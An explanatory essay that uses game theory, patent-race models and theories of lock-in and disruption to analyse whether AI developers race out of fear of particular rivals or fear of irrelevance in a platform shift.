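# How much of the AI capability race is driven by fear of irrelevance rather than fear of rivals

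## The AI race and the two fears behind it

In a capability race, AI developers compete to build more capable systems sooner than they would without pressure. The current race is mainly about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them.

Many people at leading AI companies want to slow down but say they cannot. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of these companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

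That phrase doesn't specify what the pressure is. A company that fears a rival speeds up because an identifiable competitor's progress would lower its own payoff. A company that fears irrelevance speeds up because it would lose its place in the market if it lacked the new technology in time, whoever supplied it. "Fear" here is shorthand for the expectations of loss that guide the people who set company budgets. How much each fear drives the race matters because a remedy for one may have no effect on the other.

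### Who is in the race

OpenAI and Anthropic are model companies, which train frontier models and make their money by selling access to them. Both were still losing money in August 2026, according to *AI is becoming a financial engineering business* (Joshi, 2026), so they depend on outside capital. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the newsletter writer Parekh, in *AI* (2026), expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

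SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, fits the description less neatly. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that it took that name in July 2026, five months after merging with the rocket company SpaceX. *SpaceX与特斯拉“生态化反”* (Eastland, 2026) puts SpaceX's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $10.9 billion from AI, $12.8 billion from satellite internet and $3.35 billion from rocket launches. A failure in AI would hurt SpaceX badly, but the company would still have its internet and launch businesses.

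Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large businesses before language models existed. Each controls platforms, meaning technology that other companies build on and customers come through: Alphabet has Google search and Android, Microsoft has Windows and Office, Amazon has its online store and cloud business, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram. These companies can pay for AI largely from existing earnings. Amazon's cloud division alone, whose customers include AI developers, took in $42.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, Joshi notes.

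A model company and a platform company have different things to lose. If a model company's models fall behind, its customers can leave. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described corporate technology departments that avoided long commitments so that they could switch. A platform company can probably survive a year with the second-best model, but it is threatened by a platform shift, a change in the technology on which companies build and sell most products, such as the move from personal computers to smartphones. If people start to reach information, shops and software through an AI assistant, a search engine without one loses its visitors, and it matters little whose assistant they use instead.

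The competing companies also invest in and do business with one another, so they don't form clear sides. Popa (2026) reported in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029, and that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years. Amazon was an early investor in Anthropic and also sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. No company has kept the lead for long, either. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google then overtook it, Anthropic was leading by spring, and by late April OpenAI had a new model near the top again.

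Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, put open models about four months behind the best closed models in June 2026.

Governments take part in the race mostly by steering companies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to help domestic industry and to keep key inputs from competitors, and China and the European Union have taken similar measures. Fear of a rival is easier to recognise in what governments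 do than in what companies do, because Washington has a specific rival in China.

### What a frontier model needs

A frontier developer needs compute, data centres to house it and researchers to direct it. Compute is computing capacity, which in AI comes from specialised chips. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of one such chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind (Alphabet's main AI laboratory) 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's compute drew 1.9 gigawatts of power by then, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

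Training takes only part of this compute. Developers also use it to run finished models for their users, which is called inference, and OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research. Within research, experiments took more compute in 2024 than the final training runs did. Researchers choose those experiments, and more chips can't make up for bad choices. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pressed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which Abraham and colleagues cite as a sign of how urgent the race feels to those in it.

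OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, largely from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. These four and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The four largest plan about $745 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, which covers data centres, chips and power.

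Developers have to commit this money long before they know whether they will need the capacity, because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risk in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would soon reach $1 trillion, and the company could in theory order a similar amount of compute for 2027. But if it did and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growth of five times a year instead of ten would have the same effect. Amodei therefore buys less compute than the trend would justify, which will leave Anthropic short if the trend holds.

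A platform company that builds too much computing capacity can rent out the surplus or use it for its other products. A model company does not have these options, so lenders charge it more. Epoch AI reports that Google and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying for its chips and data centres. Their backing makes the debt cheaper because both have longer records and more varied income than Anthropic. Both also profit when more of Google's chips go into use, though for Google this means helping to finance a company whose models compete with its own.

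The long lead times also mean that much of the race's pace in 2028 depends on orders that companies place in 2026, when they can only guess what competitors will have built and what customers will want, and both fears influence those guesses.

### The runner and the passenger

An AI developer that fears its rivals wants to stay ahead of them, so it would gladly slow down if they did. A developer that fears irrelevance would have no reason to slow down just because its rivals did. It is like a passenger hurrying to catch the last train, which will leave whether or not the other passengers stop hurrying.

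A company driven by fear of a rival could slow down if that rival paused, but a company driven by fear of irrelevance would have much less room to do so. Suppose OpenAI promised not to train a more capable model for a year, and Alphabet could check that it kept its word. If Alphabet's executives were spending because of OpenAI, the promise would give them a year of slack. If they were spending because they expected people to stop using search boxes, Alphabet would still need its own assistant about as soon as before, because Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would still be selling assistants and anyone could download a Chinese model a few months behind the best.

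Unlike train passengers, who don't set the timetable, AI developers together help decide when a platform shift happens, because customers can move only to products that exist. If every serious developer slowed down, the shift would come later for all of them. No single developer can delay it alone, and even all of them together could not undo what existing models already make possible.

Most companies probably feel both fears, and both are hard to argue with for the same reason. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that decision-makers may see the loss of market relevance as certain and immediate, and a catastrophe from AI as only possible and further off. Those who see the risks this way will speed up to avoid the loss they are sure of.

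### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Arguments about slowing the race rely on two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied this game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners.

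In the AI version, two developers, A and B, take the place of the suspects. Each can either race or pace. Pacing means limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A races in either case. B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines the game by this ordering of outcomes for each player, from best to worst: racing alone, pacing together, racing together, pacing alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player would gain by changing strategy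 alone. An unenforced promise to pace doesn't help, because A would want to break it even if certain that B would keep it. To get both players to pace, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from a story in Rousseau. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, used it as a starting point for thinking about the social contract. The hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives a more everyday example, in which two men sit side by side in a rowboat with one oar each, and the boat goes in circles if only one of them rows.

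| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This table differs from the previous one only in the top-left cell, where the payoff for pacing together rises from 3 to 5. A now prefers to pace if B paces, and still prefers to race if B races. Pacing together and racing together are both equilibria, and both players prefer pacing together, but doubt about each other can keep them from it. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, A's average payoff is 5*q* from pacing and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so A should pace only if *q* is above two-thirds, and races at even odds. A promise is useful here if A can check it, since neither side wants to race if the other keeps a promise to pace.

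Which table fits AI is disputed. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks). The first to reach it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either one speeds up at the expense of safety. A country that holds back while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious opponent therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which increases its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so mutual restraint is stable when *c* is above 1.2.

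*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, derives a similar condition from the probability of catastrophe. In its model, each side gets a payoff of zero if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone wins a prize, unless the system escapes control and everyone loses. Anyone who thinks the disaster is nine times as bad as the prize is good should prefer mutual restraint once the probability of disaster exceeds 10 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, arguing in part that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

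The analysis so far covers two players watching each other, so it fits fear of a rival. To add fear of irrelevance to the table, suppose that A and B both pace while half a dozen other suppliers move their customers to a new platform. The top-left cell then falls to perhaps 1 each, below the 2 they would get from racing together. Game theorists call this a deadlock. A penalty or an inspector would not help, because neither A nor B wants the agreement. They would want it only if it bound enough of the other suppliers to delay the platform shift.

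## Racing because of a particular rival

In the strict sense, a company fears a rival if its gain from going faster depends on how far along that rival is. The test is to change only the rival's progress and keep everything else the same, including what customers want and what other suppliers sell. If this changes the value of finishing a month sooner, the company is responding to that rival.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race as a contest in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. If two labs are level, finishing a month sooner raises a lab's chance of the prize from 50 to about 52 percent. If the rival is two years ahead or behind, the same month adds only about 0.9 of a percentage point. The 1.08 is illustrative, because Gan chose it to make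 the labs in the model spend half their compute on research rather than estimating it from data.

Speed matters most in this contest when the rival is close, so a company may slow down if its rival gets far enough ahead.

### Patent races

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins a prize and the others get nothing. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that the discovery comes at a random time and that a firm which spends more has a better chance of making it at any given moment. He found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed when the firms pay and found that each spends more.

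Let *V* be the prize, *x* the firm's spending, *h*(*x*) its success rate (the chance per year that it makes the discovery, if nobody has yet), *a* the combined success rate of its rivals, and *r* the interest rate. Loury's firm pays *x* once, at the start, and expects a profit of

*Vh*(*x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

Lee and Wilde's firm pays *x* every year until somebody wins, and expects

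(*Vh*(*x*) − *x*) / (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*),

minus any fixed cost of entering. An extra rival raises *a*. For a firm that has to pay up front, this lowers the chance that the money will bring anything, and the bill stays the same. For a firm that pays by the year, the extra rival also shortens the race, so a high rate of spending costs less in total.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the interest rate and the entry cost are zero, and a firm's success rate is a tenth of the square root of its spending. Each firm then spends:

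| Firms in the race | If it pays once, at the start | If it pays every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Even in the middle column the discovery comes sooner with five firms than with two, because more of them are looking for it.

AI developers commit to data centres well in advance, as in Loury's model, and pay salaries and power bills as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's, so the theory doesn't settle whether one more lab makes the existing labs spend more. In Gan's main case it does. Labs put 11 percent of their compute into research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. But that case holds the industry's total risk fixed as labs join. If each new lab instead adds its own share of risk, each lab's research can fall.

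These patent-race models have a limitation that matters for telling the two fears apart. Rivals enter the formulas only through *a*, so one strong rival and ten weak ones can have the same effect. No firm can be ahead either, because past spending doesn't improve a firm's present chances. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, calls this kind of race "memory-less". A firm in such a race hurries because some rival may finish first, regardless of which one.

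### Moving just before the other

Preemption means investing earlier than would otherwise be worthwhile in order to act before a competitor. The standard model comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Suppose two firms can adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year. Adopting first is worth 60 in year four, 50 in year three, 40 in year two and 30 in year one. Adopting second is worth 40 regardless of when the first firm adopts. Each firm would like to go first in year four, but knows that the other would then go in year three to get 50 instead of 40, so it has to consider moving in year two. Neither would move earlier than that, because going first in year one is worth only 30. One firm therefore adopts in year two and both end up with 40, so the threat of preemption has eliminated the advantage of going first.

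This equalisation holds for two firms but not always for three or more. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium. Each firm then waits if the other does, much as in the assurance game.

An established company may have more reason to preempt than a newcomer. Gilbert describes a 1982 model he built with David Newbery, in which a monopolist and a newcomer bid for a patent. If the monopolist earns 100 alone and each would earn 30 after the newcomer entered the market, the newcomer will bid up to 30 and the monopolist up to the 70 it would lose. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the result reverses if research is uncertain and the invention makes the old product worthless, because the monopolist then spends money partly to replace its own profits. If AI assistants make search engines obsolete, Alphabet's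 position is closer to Reinganum's case. In either case, the monopolist would lose its monopoly to any newcomer that succeeded, so its motive need not involve a particular rival.

### When the laggard gives up

A model can show firms responding to a particular rival's progress only if one firm can get ahead of another. In models from the 1980s by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, and by Fudenberg and others, a firm makes the discovery once its total research spending passes a threshold. Gilbert explains that firms in these models compete hard when they are close together. If one falls far enough behind, the leader can be sure of winning, so the laggard may as well drop out, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the boat in front needs only to block the wind of the boats behind.

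*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that under some conditions even an arbitrarily small head start can make rivals quit. Whether they do depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. When luck plays a part, it often can, which gives it a reason to stay in the race.

Laggards may even work harder than leaders. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert also covers, a firm's accumulated knowledge keeps producing chances of success by itself, so the leader can ease off while the follower spends more to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence in the same direction. Participants frequently chose the unsafe, faster option in every version of the game, including the one with the highest private risk. They had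 less to lose than a company does, so this is weak evidence about AI labs. Still, an AI developer that keeps spending when it is well behind may be afraid of the leader, so its spending alone doesn't show that it has some other motive.

### Trading safety for speed

In the models described so far, a firm goes faster by spending more, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) it does so by taking fewer precautions.

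Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it finds another team's success as bad as a disaster.

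Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses full safety. So more teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because skill then counts for more and cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less.

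The effect of information is more surprising. With enmity at its maximum and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capability have neither reason to take risks. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, and extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal.

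Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. Halving it cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 percent. A team loses *e* whichever of the others succeeds, so a high *e* doesn't have to come from fear of a particular rival. A company that expected to lose its market to any AI but its own would also have a high *e*.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives conditions under which the size of a potential disaster doesn't affect whether everybody stops racing.

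Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* there is a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

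Both lines contain (1 − *π*)*D*, so the term cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not depend on *D*.

In a race where the winner gets everything (*S* = 0), with *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *D* = 200 and even odds that the system is safe, deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Letting the rival deploy is worth −100. A rational player therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose 60. If *D* is 400, the payoffs become −160 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 40.

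Tan calls the values of *V* for which this happens the suicide region. In the example, it runs from 20, where leading starts to beat following, to 220, where deployment would be worthwhile in its own right. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 420 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. In a winner-take-all race, any positive *D* creates a suicide region. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so greater destruction makes an attack less attractive.

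The weak point in Tan's argument is the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys anyway. If a player could prevent deployment by holding back, holding back would be worth 0, which is better than −60. Abraham and colleagues could reach the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint is stable if disaster would be bad enough, because their players decide whether to accelerate before anyone is committed. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that can see each other stop also don't race past a certain point. Tan's result applies to a player who is sure that holding back wouldn't prevent deployment.

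The catastrophe terms also have to be equal. If the rival would deploy a year later and use the year for safety work, waiting would raise the chance of a safe system, and a large *D* would count in favour of waiting. Tan also predicts that a limited accident, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, since it would only raise estimates of *D*. But developers might also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they thought. If *π* falls from a half to a quarter in the example, the threshold for deploying doubles from 20 to 40.

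If a player thinks its own system is safer than the rival's, *D* comes back into the comparison and strengthens the reason to deploy first. Leading is then worth an extra *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With *D* at 200, a player who believes its own chance of a safe system is 60 percent and the rival's is 50 percent has a premium of 20. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so those who worry most about disaster may race hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in the public justifications of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

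The saviour premium is a very pure form of fear of a rival, because it depends on who the rival is and how careful they seem. The rest of Tan's argument assumes only that someone else will deploy if the player does not. A company afraid of irrelevance could reason the same way without being able to name a particular rival.

### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can withdraw a product if it turns out to be dangerous. Each can release its system now, or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when the other joins, for example because its users have supplied data for improving the product.

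Suppose a safe system earns a total of 100 in each period, an unsafe one costs 100 in liability before its makers withdraw it, and firms that sell at the same time split both equally. There is a 55 percent chance that the systems are unsafe. They are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and testing finds every fault. The model then gives each firm these payoffs, depending on how much of the market a first mover keeps:

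| First mover's later share | Both test first | Releases now, rival tests | Tests, rival releases now | Both release now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| 65% | 22.5 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| 55% | 22.5 | 14.8 | 20.3 | 17.5 |

If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 65 percent it is an assurance game, and at 55 percent each firm prefers to test regardless of what the other does. The dispute over which game fits the AI race is therefore partly about how much of the market a first mover can keep.

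Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in the 65 percent case, where both firms release now, a race to the bottom driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out. A firm in this case is responding to one competitor and would gladly wait if that competitor waited, so its motive is fear of a rival, even though "FOMO" sounds like fear of irrelevance.

Competition can also make firms release systems more slowly than would be best for the two of them together. If tests are unreliable, the surest way to learn whether a system is safe is to let a rival release a similar one. In another version of the example, the chance of an unsafe system is 60 percent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55 percent. Each firm would earn 10 if both released now. But either could earn 18 by letting the other go first, and only 2 by going first alone, so both wait and earn about 7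 each. When a failure would do great harm to society, however, Choi and colleagues find that the public is usually better off if neither releases early.

As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the typical problem changes from firms releasing too early to firms waiting too long. At very high risk, no firm releases early, with or without competition. A race to the bottom is more likely when competing firms have similar systems. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm can expect a competitor later and gains more by taking customers before that competitor arrives.

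All of this depends on being able to withdraw a faulty system before it does further harm. This approach suits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than a system that has escaped its developer's control. If a rival's experiment led to such an escape, nobody could safely learn from it.

### Does the winner take most?

A lab has less reason to fear a rival when beating that rival brings less advantage. In the example from Tan's model, giving the follower 40 percent of the value raises the threshold for deploying from 20 to 100. Gan starts by assuming that three racing labs have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize by half as much, the labs cut the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If a head start doesn't improve those odds at all, the chance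 of catastrophe falls to 12 percent.

There are several reasons to expect a lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues argue that users' questions and corrections help improve a model, and that people may be reluctant to replace a personal AI agent once it knows their habits. They also cite Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's argument that a lab with better internal models will build the next generation faster, because it can use those models for its own programming and research. Its lead would then grow until nobody could catch up.

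Others doubt that these advantages are so strong. Choi and colleagues cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an edge when competitors can get similar data or when more of it soon stops improving a model much. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what they would gain from it. Leaders also seemed to struggle to stay ahead in the 2026 market. The top position kept changing hands, open models were close behind, and corporate customers were free to switch.

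This record is good evidence against a permanent lead today, but the argument about AI doing AI research is mostly about a later stage. Gan's equations cover the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms human experts in every field. In this model, better AI speeds up research, so a lab going at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the progress and only 3 for the second. A second lab with the same amount of compute that starts three months late has made about 70 percent of the progress when the leader finishes, and the two labs' systems could differ enormously in what they can do. But the second lab finishes only about five weeks after the leader, because it goes through the same acceleration and, as compute keeps growing, has more compute at each stage than the leader had.

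So faster research does not make a lead permanent by itself. The leader would also need more compute than the follower, or would have to use its five-week lead to stop the follower from catching up, for example by locking in customers or sabotaging the other lab. Tan assumes that the first to deploy gains complete dominance, and the suicide region is much less alarming without that assumption. If the assumption is right, a lead of a few weeks could decide who dominates, and companies would have reason to fear a close rival however easily customers switch now.

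Executives have to order data centres before anyone can find out whether the first lab will dominate or customers will keep switching between labs, so their spending probably depends more on which outcome they expect than on which one is right. An executive who expects the first lab to dominate will watch the nearest competitor closely. One who expects customers to keep switching has less to lose from finishing a few months late, but still needs a model good enough to attract them.

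## Racing to avoid irrelevance in a platform shift

In the strict sense, a company fears irrelevance if it expects its payoff to collapse unless it reaches some minimum capability by some date, regardless of any single competitor's position. Suppose a company will earn 100 a year if it has a good enough AI assistant by the time its customers want one, and 20 if it doesn't. Spending that raises its chance of being ready from 70 to 80 percent is then worth 0.1 × 80 = 8 a year, whether the leading developer is one month ahead or two years ahead. In Gan's contest, by contrast, the value of finishing a month sooner fell by about half when the rival was two years away.

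A company that fears irrelevance can stop hurrying once it is sure to be ready in time. But in AI, the minimum quality customers accept keeps rising because they compare each assistant with the others on sale. Suppose they will consider any assistant at least as good as the third-best. If the best developer stops work for a year, the others keep improving, and the minimum rises almost as fast as before. With only two suppliers, each would have to keep up with the other, and fear of irrelevance would be hard to separate from fear of rivals. The distinction therefore requires a market with several suppliers, or at least a company that expects one.

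The fear-of-irrelevance explanation also needs a reason why arriving late would hurt a company so much. A company that is a year late with a new kind of printer can usually still sell printers.

### Lock-in

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Economists call this increasing returns, and Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how it can lock a market into one technology. In a simple version of his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half get a value of 10 from A and 6 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

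At first everyone picks their own favourite. But if B happens to get more than 40 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than 4, so even customers who like A better choose B, and from then on its lead can only grow. Arthur concluded that a market can settle on an inferior technology in this way. He also concluded that nobody can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily reverse the outcome. The market may lock in even more readily if customers try to guess what later customers will choose.

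A latecomer has different things to fear depending on whether the market locks in to a shared standard or to one company's product. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a track width is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use it. Many companies can build locomotives for the winning gauge. A locomotive builder needs to adopt that gauge in time but doesn't need to care who laid the first track, so it fears irrelevance rather than a particular rival. For lock-in to one company's product, the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, gives the examples of Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista. Myspace had good reason to fear Facebook in particular, although early on it could not have known which of many sites would overtake it.

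AI assistants may or may not lock users in. Corporate customers in 2026 still switch models easily, which is evidence against lock-in to one developer. Users seem more likely to become locked in to assistants in general as the usual way of using a computer, since people who have let an assistant run their errands may not want to go back to search boxes and menus.

### Bundling

A company can also lose its customers to a larger company in an adjacent market that gives away a similar product. In *Platform Envelopment*, Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007) call this kind of entry envelopment. One platform company bundles another's function with its own product and so reaches the customers they already share.

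Their main example is RealNetworks, which invented streaming media software and had more than 90 percent of the market in 1998. Microsoft added its own media player to Windows and the matching server software to Windows NT, at no extra charge. The player offered no major improvement over Real's, but Real rapidly lost market share. Real could lose customers even with a better product. Suppose a customer values Real's software at 20 and pays 10 for it. If Windows comes with a player worth 15 to that customer, Real's software adds only 5, less than its price. Real also loses the network effect that had protected it, because broadcasters prefer the format that most listeners have.

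Envelopment gives companies a reason to fear firms that don't yet compete in their market. A maker of AI assistants could add search, documents and shopping to its product, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each lose business. These three can do the same by adding assistants to products that people already use every day.

A 2010 revision of the paper sorts 42 examples of such attacks by outcome, and most were less damaging than the one on RealNetworks. The attacker largely or fully displaced the target in 4 of them. In 30, the attacker entered successfully but the target kept its position, and in 8 the attack failed or was going badly. Eisenmann and colleagues collected these cases to develop their theory, so they aren't a representative sample, and some of the verdicts soon went out of date. For example, the revision counts Blockbuster as a successful attacker because it had started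 renting out DVDs by post to hold off Netflix, but Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy two months after the revision.

### Disruption and inflection points

In his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen explained how a well-run company can lose its market to a worse product. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates the argument. Established companies improve their products faster than most customers' needs grow. This leaves room for a product that is inferior by the usual standards but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. The established company ignores it because its best customers don't want it and the margins are low. The newcomer selling it then improves the product until it can take those customers too.

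One of Christensen's examples was steel. In the late 1970s, small mills that could make only low-quality steel started selling the bars that reinforce concrete. The large steel companies let them have that business, which was dirty and earned little. The small mills improved and began making better bars and structural steel, and eventually steel plate.

Whether an innovation is disruptive depends on the company facing it. Christensen and colleagues point out that the internet helped catalogue retailers do what they already did but undermined shops. AI looks similar. It gives Amazon's cloud division more computing to sell, but it may take away the page of links where Google sells advertising.

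The theory fits today's race poorly in one respect, because it predicts that established companies will neglect the new technology, but the four largest hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Christensen and colleagues describe one possible reason. Clark Gilbert studied newspapers facing digital media and found that companies put more money into an innovation if their executives saw it as a threat than if they saw it as an opportunity. The money often didn't help, because other habits kept the newspapers from changing. The newspaper that stayed on top had set up its digital business as a separate venture from the start. Fear of irrelevance can therefore explain high spending even when the spending is ineffective.

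Andrew Grove, then chief executive of the chip maker Intel, gave this fear its best-known name, the "strategic inflection point", in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. *Keynote Transcript* (Grove, 1998) defines the term as a change in a company's surroundings that forces it to fundamentally change its strategy. By 1998, Grove had heard Christensen talk about steel and recognised that Intel was in a similar position, because it had ignored the cheapest computers. Their share of American retail sales had since risen from 3–5 percent to 20 percent.

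Grove admitted he had never found a satisfactory way to tell an inflection point from an ordinary change. He offered a "silver bullet test", in which executives ask which competitor they would shoot if they had only one bullet. If the answer changes, an inflection point may be under way. He also warned that data describe a company's past, so people who see an inflection point coming will lose any argument settled by data. He may well be right, but this reasoning also lets an executive who believes in an inflection point dismiss any figures against it.

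### Whether a dominant company hurries or waits

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive market. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its old product and would earn 120 from a new one that makes the old one obsolete. The monopolist would gain only 20 by introducing the new product, while a newcomer would gain the full 120. Economists call this the replacement effect. Gilbert explains that Arrow's monopolist faces no competition in the old or the new technology, so it keeps its 100 if it does nothing.

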